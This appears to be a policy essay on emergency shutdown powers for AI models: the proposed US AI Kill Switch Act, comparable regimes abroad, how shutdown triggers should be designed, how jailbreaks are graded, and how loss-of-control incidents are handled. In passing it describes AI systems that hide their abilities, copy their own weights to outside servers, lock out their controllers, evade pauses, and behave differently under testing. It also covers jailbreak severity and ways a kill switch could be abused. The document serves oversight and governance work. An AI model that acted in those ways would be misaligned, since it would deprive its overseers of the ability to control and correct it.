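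A developer ordered to shut down a model must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and warn users where it can. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no answer by then, the petition legally counts as refused. The developer can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, provided it files within 60 days.

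The bill reasonably keeps the order in force while a petition is pending. Otherwise every developer would file one immediately, and a dangerous model would keep running for another week. But this makes the quality of the review more important, and the review is weak because the official who issued the order also decides the petition and can refuse it by doing nothing. Treating silence as a refusal is at least better than leaving the petition unanswered for months, because the developer knows when to stop waiting and rely on the court. The bill sets no deadline for the court, though. Judges could suspend an order while they consider it, but they often defer to the government on security.

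Any action the Secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This is the bill's main protection against excessive orders, and a court could enforce it. For instance, if one customer's account caused the incident, the developer could argue that DHS should have suspended only that account.

But the wording only requires the response to be proportionate to the incident; it doesn't require weighing the harm the response might do. Cutting off the hypothetical ambulance service could be proportionate to a serious attack and still lead to deaths. DHS would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for individual orders, and it should. The list of measures is also open-ended, so an ambitious Secretary could try to order something that isn't on it, such as a permanent change to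 a model's safeguards.

The bill sets no end date for an order, so a shutdown could continue indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline, whereas the Federal Reserve has seven days to explain an emergency lending programme.

After a hearing, a company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency section. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company that earns $100 million a day could afford to ignore the order for a while. The more serious threat to such a company is that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law.

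In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. If that fails, somebody will have to introduce it again, but Lieu will be in a better position by then because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

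### Powers to halt and duties to report

Some governments can already halt a model. Others can only demand to hear about incidents.

| Law or proposal | Can officials halt a model? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after a covered incident | 15 days | In committee |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Without undue delay for the most capable models; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | In force |
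| UK members of parliament's proposal | Yes | No deadline specific to AI | The government rejected calls for a kill switch |
| China's emergency framework | Yes, regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

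The European Commission can only make a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The process is slow, however, because the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks.

China's regulators can probably act fastest. The country's national emergency plan has covered AI safety incidents since 2025, and its 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service for serious violations. But the same rules forbid content that threatens the state's authority, so regulators can use the power to suspend services for censorship as well as safety. Anyone drafting a shutdown law elsewhere should consider how a government could use it to suppress criticism.

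SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither lets officials order a shutdown. A prompt report can still help in an emergency. An official who hears that a model is helping people attack hospital software can warn other hospitals that afternoon, whereas a report that arrives fifteen days after the incident is useful mainly for working out what went wrong.

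SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, so it might not cover an attack that was stealing millions of patient records. The EU's code of practice varies the deadline with the type of harm, allowing two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Allowing more time for a death than for a power cut seems odd, though the cause of a death can take longer to establish. A better approach might copy the nuclear industry, with a quick phone call first and the full report later, since a developer can report an incident before understanding it.

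California may soon go further. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November after consulting a panel of four experts. The recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. They would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

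That condition is a good idea because it gives the developer, which knows the system best, the first chance to deal with the problem, and reserves the government's power for companies that won't. It needs a time limit, because a company could otherwise delay without refusing by promising to look into the matter. It also wouldn't cover a company that tried to stop the system and failed.

The recommendations are a change of direction for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. Congress could obstruct new state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill on oversight of advanced AI, would have barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting.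 One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but hasn't published the new text.

### Should governments have this power at all?

Lieu and Moran point out that no federal law requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working way of stopping them. They argue that this is dangerous now that AI systems can move money and carry out cyberattacks, rather than only answer questions. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed means of shutdown. The question was about companies' ability to stop a model, and voters may feel differently about who gets to order a shutdown.

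Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". On this view, companies that can stop their AI agents will be able to sell them for more sensitive work. If so, most companies would build in a way to stop them even if no law required it. Many already have one, since a developer that controls its own servers can usually turn a model off.

The stronger argument for a government power is that a company may not want to shut off its own system. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that companies have poor incentives to use one. A government order partly overcomes that reluctance, particularly if it applies to every company with the same problem.

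Some people in the industry agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if the law protects companies against arbitrary use. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September. An unexplained order shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, so the company has good reason to want both the power and the protection written into law. It might also benefit if new rules burdened smaller competitors more, though the $500 million threshold makes that less likely here.

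The bill meets Amodei's condition only in part. It names the official responsible, gives the company access to a court, and requires the government to identify an incident, which it didn't have to do in June. But an order would have no end date and would be reviewed by the person who made it, so the power could still be used arbitrarily. The bill also wouldn't let the government block a release beforehand. A power to do that would have to rely on test results, and it would belong in the ordinary approval rules more than in an emergency law.

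Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, are more doubtful. They warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The bill clearly states who decides. To guide the choice of what to shut off, it provides a list of options and the word "proportionate", which leaves a lot to the official's judgement but is probably as much as a law can do in advance. Their doubt about when a shutdown is justified is the most serious, since the definition of lost control could cover almost any misbehaving chatbot. Congress could fix that by tightening the definition, so it is a better reason to amend the bill than to reject it.

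### Could someone attack the switch?

A mechanism that can stop a model used by thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies would be an obvious target for attackers. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a kill switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures.

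The danger depends on where the switch is. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. A runaway AI system would find this hard to resist, but an attacker could abuse it very easily by blocking the messages for a minute, without having to forge any. An ordinary network fault might also stop the chips.

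The Kill Switch Act would leave the shutdown controls with the developer. DHS would send an order to the developer's staff rather than shut down a model itself. Most developers can already switch off their own models, so someone who broke into their control systems could cause a shutdown today. The bill therefore adds less risk than the objection suggests.

The power to order a shutdown does create one new risk, that someone will forge the order. In 2021 hackers used stolen police email accounts to send fake emergency requests to Apple and Meta, and both companies handed over customer data. A fake shutdown order that arrived late on a Friday, with a threatened penalty of $20 million a day, might work just as well. The developer should therefore confirm every order by calling CISA on a number it already has, much as it would call the hospital before lifting a classifier. At least two people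 should have to approve a full shutdown, using accounts that don't depend on the model or on the company's ordinary passwords.

Bambauer and Nguyen imagine an AI system that has locked its controllers out by changing the passwords on its own servers. They imply that a switch that relied on those passwords would fail. This is a good reason to have a physical way of cutting the power or the network connection, and to test it, rather than to have no switch.

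The point about resilience is right, but it supports the bill as much as it undermines it. If hospitals have working fallbacks, an attacker gains less by triggering a shutdown, and the government can order one itself with less fear of the consequences. Congress could require both the fallbacks and a shutdown mechanism.

### Which agency should decide?

CISA is a reasonable choice in some respects. It works with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and water systems, so it can find out who would suffer if a model went offline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also decide in detail which companies and incidents the law covers. But its expertise is in computer security, and it may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities or has misunderstood its instructions.

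The government's specialists in that question work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The bill requires DHS to consult the Commerce Secretary but doesn't mention CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI had a higher opinion of Fable's original safeguards than the Commerce Department's leaders did in June. A law could require CAISI to give a written technical opinion before any shutdown of more than a day or two, and require DHS to explain any disagreement in writing.

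Making the decision independent is harder. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The government also buys AI, and may be in a dispute with the company it wants to shut down, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. One alternative is a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose commissioners serve fixed terms and have their own technical staff. But a new commission for AI would take years to build, and presidents have been testing how independent such bodies are. In the meantime, Congress could have someone other than the Secretary decide the petition, such as a small panel of technically qualified judges who had to answer within five days.

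Outside testers could provide evidence, but their independence needs protection too. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The California panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. An auditor who didn't need to please the company would be more credible, both when confirming a government's claim that a model was dangerous and when disputing a mistaken one.

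Lieu asks whether the industry would rather have one federal authority or 50 state ones. For an emergency shutdown, one federal authority is clearly better. A state can keep driverless cars off its own freeways, but a model used everywhere is hard to stop in one state alone. If California had its own shutdown power, the state might cut off a model that hospitals in Ohio use, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California. Ohio voters have no say in California's government.

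A government shouldn't be able to order a developer to loosen its safeguards, even in an emergency, because officials would be tempted to use that power for their own purposes. They could still help the hypothetical hospital that needs a classifier lifted. CISA could confirm that the hospital is under attack and that the caller works there. The developer would still decide whether to lift the classifier, but it would have better evidence than the caller's word.

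### Models that run abroad or on anyone's computer

Britain's debate over an AI kill switch illustrates the limits of national power. Members of parliament proposed a shutdown power in 2026, but *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title quotes an objection to the idea, that a British switch wouldn't stop American AI systems.

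The objection is correct, but Britain could still order data centres on its territory to stop running a model, tell British hospitals to stop using it, and ask internet providers to block it. China's rules on generative AI already provide for blocking foreign services that break Chinese law. People can get around blocking by disguising their location, but it would protect most ordinary users and organisations.

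The right place to intervene depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes switches at several levels, from the chips to the network to the software, and notes that the developer doesn't always control them. If criminals are using a commercial model, the developer can block their accounts. If an AI agent has escaped, stopping it may take several organisations working together, each controlling a different part.

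This exposes a weakness in the Kill Switch Act. One of its examples of lost control is a model that gets hold of its own weights. If the model then copied them to a rented server in another country, DHS could order the developer to shut down, but the copy would keep running. The bill lets the Secretary give orders to the company that had the incident, but gives no clear power over the server's owner, even if the server is in the United States. Congress should extend the power to cloud hosts, limited to the computers involved. The United States would have to ask for help with a server abroad, so governments should agree beforehand whom to contact. Vermeer told Hall that a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, though he thought local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

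A US order can also have unintended effects abroad. When a developer in San Francisco shuts down a model, European hospitals that use it lose access at the same moment, and the bill gives foreign governments no right to a warning. Adding that right for allies whose essential services depend on the model would be a small change.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because no order will delete every copy once a developer has published the weights. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud hosts to stop running the model. Acting within the first hour might limit the spread. Later orders would still keep the model from people who don't have powerful computers of their own, but they wouldn't stop a determined criminal group. The bill would hardly affect a company that published a model without running it for others, although when DHS updated the definitions, it would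 have to consider how companies release their weights.

So for open-weight models, most of the protection has to come from testing before release or from the organisations an attacker might target. If the model that could attack the hospital's records software had been open-weight, there would have been no service to switch off. CISA's best option would have been to get the software's manufacturer to fix the flaw and to make sure every hospital installed the fix that night.

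## How should trigger conditions be written?

The AI Kill Switch Act could let officials shut down a chatbot for flattering people, but might not let them shut down one that explains how to disable an insulin pump until someone has used the instructions. Both problems come from how Lieu and Moran wrote the bill's trigger condition. Anyone writing such a condition has to decide how precise to make it and how much proof to require.

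### A number or a judgement?

A precise threshold, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500, lets people act without arguing, and anyone can check afterwards whether it was met. A broad standard, such as the Federal Reserve's "unusual and exigent circumstances", covers events that nobody foresaw. But whoever relies on it has to defend their judgement that it was met, so they may hesitate to act.

Trigger conditions based on precise numbers can exclude serious harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) imagine a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall below California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Vague conditions also cause problems because they are hard to apply. One test in the AI Act is whether an incident infringes EU law on fundamental rights,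 which an engineer can't work out while the incident is happening.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, which use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a disruption of over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check these from its own records. Such thresholds suit AI less well, because the first working attack on a hospital's software may affect only one hospital. An AI developer would do better to count early signs it can see, such as suspicious requests.

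Trigger conditions should probably consist of a precise list for foreseeable events and one broad clause for everything else. The broad clause should allow only mild measures unless a second person agrees, and whoever uses it should have to write down why. For example, an engineer who saw something strange that wasn't on the list could slow a function on their own, but would need a second person's agreement to shut down the whole service.

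Companies also need to know what the conditions are. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of the most advanced models but didn't release it publicly. Secrecy keeps exact thresholds from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying unpublished criteria fairly when they decide whether to step in.

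### Should anyone wait for harm?

Developers often see evidence of a danger but not of any harm that results. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, the developer's records contain the explanation but not what the user did with it. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, the developer would have to wait to act, possibly until people fell ill.

Gomez and colleagues propose acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. Their automatic triggers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control.

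But warning signs produce false alarms. If every jailbreak counted as an emergency, developers would constantly be in one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

Some harm is also always present at a low rate. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that responded to any such user would always be active, but if it required a single severe incident, it might never be met. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses rise above an agreed level. A sudden jump in that 0.07% after an update would be a good reason to withdraw the update. Somebody other than the developer should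 help set the normal level, because a developer with a bad record could otherwise treat that record as normal.

### How likely does the danger have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a measure needs. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to halt a service.

- *p* is the probability that the anomaly is serious.
- *C* is the cost of the halt if it turns out to be needless.
- *L* is the harm the halt would avert if the anomaly is serious, minus the cost of the halt itself.

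If the engineer halts the service, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the halt is needless, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the engineer does nothing, the expected cost is *pL*. Halting is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the engineer should halt when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the harm is nine times the cost of a false alarm, for example, the engineer should act once the probability passes 10%.

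Now suppose a developer looks at 10,000 anomalies a year and only one is serious. A detector catches 95% of serious anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds accurate, but 1% of the 9,999 harmless anomalies is about 100 false flags a year, against an average of 0.95 correct ones. The probability that a flagged anomaly is serious is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

A needless halt costs $2 million, and a justified one averts $50 million of harm. Halting is therefore worthwhile if the probability that it's justified is at least 2/52, or 3.8%, and one flag isn't enough to reach that. Slowing the service costs $0.1 million if needless and averts $25 million of harm if justified. One flag is enough to justify slowing, since the threshold is 0.1/25.1, or 0.4%.

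Halting after every flag would waste about $200 million a year on false alarms and avert about $48 million of harm on average. Slowing after every flag would waste about $10 million a year and avert about $24 million.

While the service is slow, the developer can run a second detector that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the second detector also flags the anomaly, the probability rises to about 47%.

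| Evidence | Probability that the anomaly is serious | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.01% | None |
| One flag | 0.9% | Slow the service |
| One flag, but the second detector finds nothing | 0.05% | Restore normal speed |
| Two flags | 47% | Halt the service |

The 3.8% threshold applies when the only alternative to a halt is doing nothing. If the developer can also slow the service, a halt is the better choice only above about 7%, because slowing the service averts half the harm at a twentieth of the cost. A developer with several measures of increasing severity should compare each one with the next milder one.

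### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on how common serious anomalies are, and developers can only guess at that. If one in 1,000 were serious, a single flag would mean an 8.7% probability of a serious anomaly and justify a halt. If one in 100,000 were, the same flag wouldn't even justify a slowdown. Better estimates may take a while. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, presents a research agenda of open questions about how to calculate such risks.

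Detectors also tend to make the same mistakes. If one wrongly flags a university security class because students are asking for attack code, another may well do the same. If the second detector wrongly flagged half of the harmless cases that the first had wrongly flagged, the probability after two flags would be only 1.8%. The developer would then do better to get different evidence, perhaps by phoning the university, than to buy a third detector.

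The formula also leaves out time. If an attack did $5 million of damage an hour, waiting an hour for the second detector after one flag would cost about $47,000 on average, far less than a needless $2 million halt. But if the attack could finish in ten minutes, an hour-long check would come too late, and the engineer would have to decide on the first flag alone.

Another problem is deciding whose losses to count. Hospitals and patients would bear most of the $50 million loss. A company that counted only its own share, say $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, would wait until the probability reached 29%. A developer therefore has good reason to show its figures to someone who represents the people at risk.

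Finally, the formula sets impractically low probability thresholds for catastrophes. If a halt costs $2 million and might avert $1 trillion of harm, the threshold is one in 500,000, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. A short list of automatic triggers is more practical for dangers on that scale.

An engineer shouldn't have to do any of this arithmetic during an incident. The developer can do it beforehand and turn the results into conditions that are easy to check. In the hypothetical hospital case, they might read:

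1. If suspicious coding requests rise tenfold within half an hour, slow the code-running function for new accounts.
2. If a specialist then tries the suspicious phrasing and gets a working attack, switch the function off for everyone except safety-critical customers.
3. If the specialist gets nothing dangerous, restore normal speed.

### Grading a jailbreak

The second condition depends on somebody deciding how dangerous a jailbreak is. When the US government moved against Fable 5 in June 2026, no common standard existed for this. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller draft in early July. The draft covers hacking only. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

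| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
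| How easily can attackers find it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question gets level 0 without further grading.

That first score changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

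This makes sense for an attacker's choices at a given moment, but it has the same weakness as the competitor clauses in companies' safety frameworks. Once one careless developer releases a model that will perform a dangerous task for anyone, a jailbreak that gets another model to perform it no longer counts as a gain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already described the choice of baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

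The jailbreak in the hypothetical hospital case would score high for ease of discovery because someone posted it online. But if it exploited only one flaw in the records software, it would score zero for breadth, even though every hospital with that software might be at risk. To allow for such cases, Anthropic lets graders raise the calculated level if a single output is dangerous enough, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. Graders can never lower the calculated level.

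That last rule is useful because a developer grading its own model will usually want a lower score, but it doesn't stop the developer from giving low scores in the first place. Anthropic found that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak behind the June order would probably have scored zero or close to it. The evidence supports that score, but it would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had done the grading.

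The developer also can't decide what to do from a severity level alone, because it leaves out the harm that acting could cause. Two jailbreaks might both reach level 3, one in a function that hobbyists use and the other in the function that plans ambulance routes. The developer could switch off the hobbyists' function at once but would have to be much more careful with the ambulance function.

Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Its example is one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It would be better to begin with a narrow restriction as soon as the danger looks likely, since a slowdown requires much less proof than a halt.

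CNAS had proposed similar questions a few days earlier, along with a useful one about whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long task that an AI agent carries out alone. An agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do far more damage than a chatbot that gives one bad reply.

By November the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The system grades jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. Like Anthropic's draft, it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. A shared scale would at least let a developer and a government disagree about a particular score instead of about what "serious" means.

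### When should other countries hear about it?

Gomez and Machado designed the criteria in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* for that decision, not for overriding deployment rules. Assessors first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scheme, since some laws exclude military uses. They then check the list of automatic triggers. If none applies, they look for related incidents with the same cause and rate the severity of the harm on a five-level scale, counting related incidents together. Finally, they ask whether the incident is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share.

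The researchers tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five would have called for a full international response, two for a warning and three for no action. One of the warnings concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, so a rule based on harm would not have triggered a warning.

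The sexualised images that Grok produced were harder to classify. At the peak, users created about 6,700 an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The criteria covered the case because they group related incidents. The harm reached level 3 in several categories but not level 4 in any, and the scale had no way to add up harm across categories.

Another result shows that the question about AI's role comes too early in the criteria. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped. The criteria led to no action because that question comes before the list of automatic triggers. But if there is a fair chance that a model is helping people make poisons, its developer should be told that day. It would be better to estimate the probability that AI played a role than to require confirmation, and to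 require less evidence in the most dangerous cases.

The test is encouraging but small. The people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

### Loss of control and the missing thresholds

The gap is widest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response in their RAND study. Experts don't even agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

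They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is a reason to base triggers on early signs, but nobody agrees what those signs are. They recommend a shared definition, detection criteria, and regular exercises to test the escalation procedures.

Companies' frontier safety frameworks don't fill the gap. Papadatos (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median score was 18%.

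*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases the response on how control was lost. If control is lost by accident, for example because many AI agents interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers should stop the activity. If a system is deliberately resisting its operators, people should authorise increasingly strong measures, starting with closer monitoring and isolation and, in the very worst case, ending with shutting down power supplies.

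The distinction is sensible, but staff may not know which kind of incident they have until it is nearly over. They could start with an automatic pause in either case. If the system got around the pause, that would be strong evidence that the problem wasn't an accident.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a way to define incidents without a complete list of warning signs. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that it doesn't threaten national security, with test results supporting each claim. One claim might be that the model can't help someone with technical skills but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

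In the hypothetical hospital case, the incident would begin when the developer discovered that the new phrasing produced working attacks, before the hospital had noticed any intruders. Near misses would count too. OpenAI already has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its safety reasoning may no longer be valid, so it has some of the information such a scheme would need.

Almost every new jailbreak weakens some claim a little, so the definition works better as a trigger for a report than for a shutdown. It also rewards vague claims, because a developer who promised only that its model was "reasonably safe" would rarely have to report anything. Someone outside the company should therefore check before release that the claims are specific enough to be proved false.

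### Who confirms the facts?

In June 2026, Amazon, Anthropic and the government all commented on how serious the Fable jailbreak was, and none of them was neutral. CNAS wants a permanent process run by the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency. Their staff would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models, grade them and decide when to make them public. Testing other models early would have helped a lot in June, because the dispute was largely about whether Fable had done anything unusual.

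These agencies aren't entirely neutral either. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the restrictions, and the National Security Agency, which also breaks into foreign computers, may prefer to keep some flaws secret. Publishing the test method and the grade, without the dangerous details, would make it harder to distort the result.

Other proposals assign the checking to other bodies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would have plenty of expertise, but each company might go easy on the others in the hope of similar treatment.

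*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that US agencies define the hazard levels and that independent examiners work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. On-site examiners could provide the quickest outside confirmation, since they could watch staff reproduce a jailbreak the same day.

The evidence also has to reach the people who need it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer, or to nobody, although the same flaw may affect several companies. It recommends a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* adds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's new programme for Fable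 5 is more open, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies.

None of these bodies could confirm anything in the first half hour, so the conditions for a mild restriction should rely only on facts the staff on duty can check themselves. Outside confirmation can come later, as a condition for keeping a severe restriction in place.

### When the source has something to gain

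A report is useful evidence only if the source is more likely to make it when the danger is real. In the worked example, the detector was 95 times as likely to flag a serious anomaly as a harmless one. If a competitor reported every serious flaw in a rival's model but also half of the harmless ones, its report would only double the odds that a flaw was serious.

A source can also be more believable when its warning goes against its own interests. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power, so it stood to lose money if Fable went offline, which was a reason to take its warning seriously. Officials still needed to test the claim, because a source with honest motives can misjudge how serious a flaw is.

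A reported jailbreak is easier to check than most accusations. If a competitor supplies the exact wording, the developer can try it and see whether it works, whatever the competitor's motives. The developer should ask a source with a stake in the outcome for a demonstration, and use a narrow restriction while it checks. It should be slower to act on a claim that nobody can reproduce, unless the possible harm is extreme.

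The developer also has an interest in how reports are judged. If its staff conclude that a problem reported in its most profitable model is harmless, someone who doesn't work on that model should repeat the test.

### Why loosening needs stronger evidence

The same formula applies to loosening a safeguard, but here the larger loss comes from acting by mistake. Suppose lifting the classifier for the hospital's security staff would prevent $1 million of damage if their request is genuine, but cause $50 million of harm if it really came from the intruders. The developer should agree only if the probability that the request is genuine exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. In the earlier example, the probability threshold for a halt was below 4%.

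One check may not be enough to reach 98%. Suppose half of such requests are genuine, and a phone call correctly identifies the caller 95% of the time. A call that confirms the caller's identity raises the probability that the request is genuine to only 95%. A second, independent check that is just as reliable would raise it to 99.7%. This is a good reason to require two people to approve an override that loosens the rules, provided they don't both rely on the same evidence.

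The developer needs less certainty to grant a smaller request. If the hospital only wanted an explanation of commands that the intruders had already used, a mistake might cause $100,000 of harm, and the threshold would fall to about 9%. The developer should still phone first, because a call takes almost no time or money.

The requester also has more control over the evidence than an ordinary person raising an alarm. Intruders can choose when to ask, invent an urgent reason and supply documents stolen from the hospital. If they control its phone system as well as its passwords, they could pass several checks that look independent. At least one confirmation should therefore come from outside the hospital, for example CISA.

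## How can emergency authority be kept narrow and temporary?

Suppose the developer checks the hospital's story, gets a second approval and lifts the classifier for the hospital's security staff. Somebody still has to restore it, but by next week the people who lifted it may have forgotten, or the hospital may not want to give up a convenient exemption. This problem is familiar in constitutional law, because governments often need extra powers in a crisis and tend to keep them afterwards.

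### A dictator for six months

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was a temporary official with emergency powers. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) explains that the people who declared the emergency didn't wield those powers. The Senate would ask the two consuls, who normally ran the government, to appoint a dictator. The consul who made the choice couldn't pick himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and couldn't start an offensive war. He had to leave office after six months, and nobody could extend his term.

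Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety Roman dictators over three centuries and reports that none stayed past the six-month limit. The limit may not fully explain that record. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and argues that laws are only one of the restraints on people in power. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, also disputes the common view of the dictator's powers. The old limit didn't stop Sulla and then Julius Caesar from taking the title without a time limit, more than a century after the original office fell out of use.

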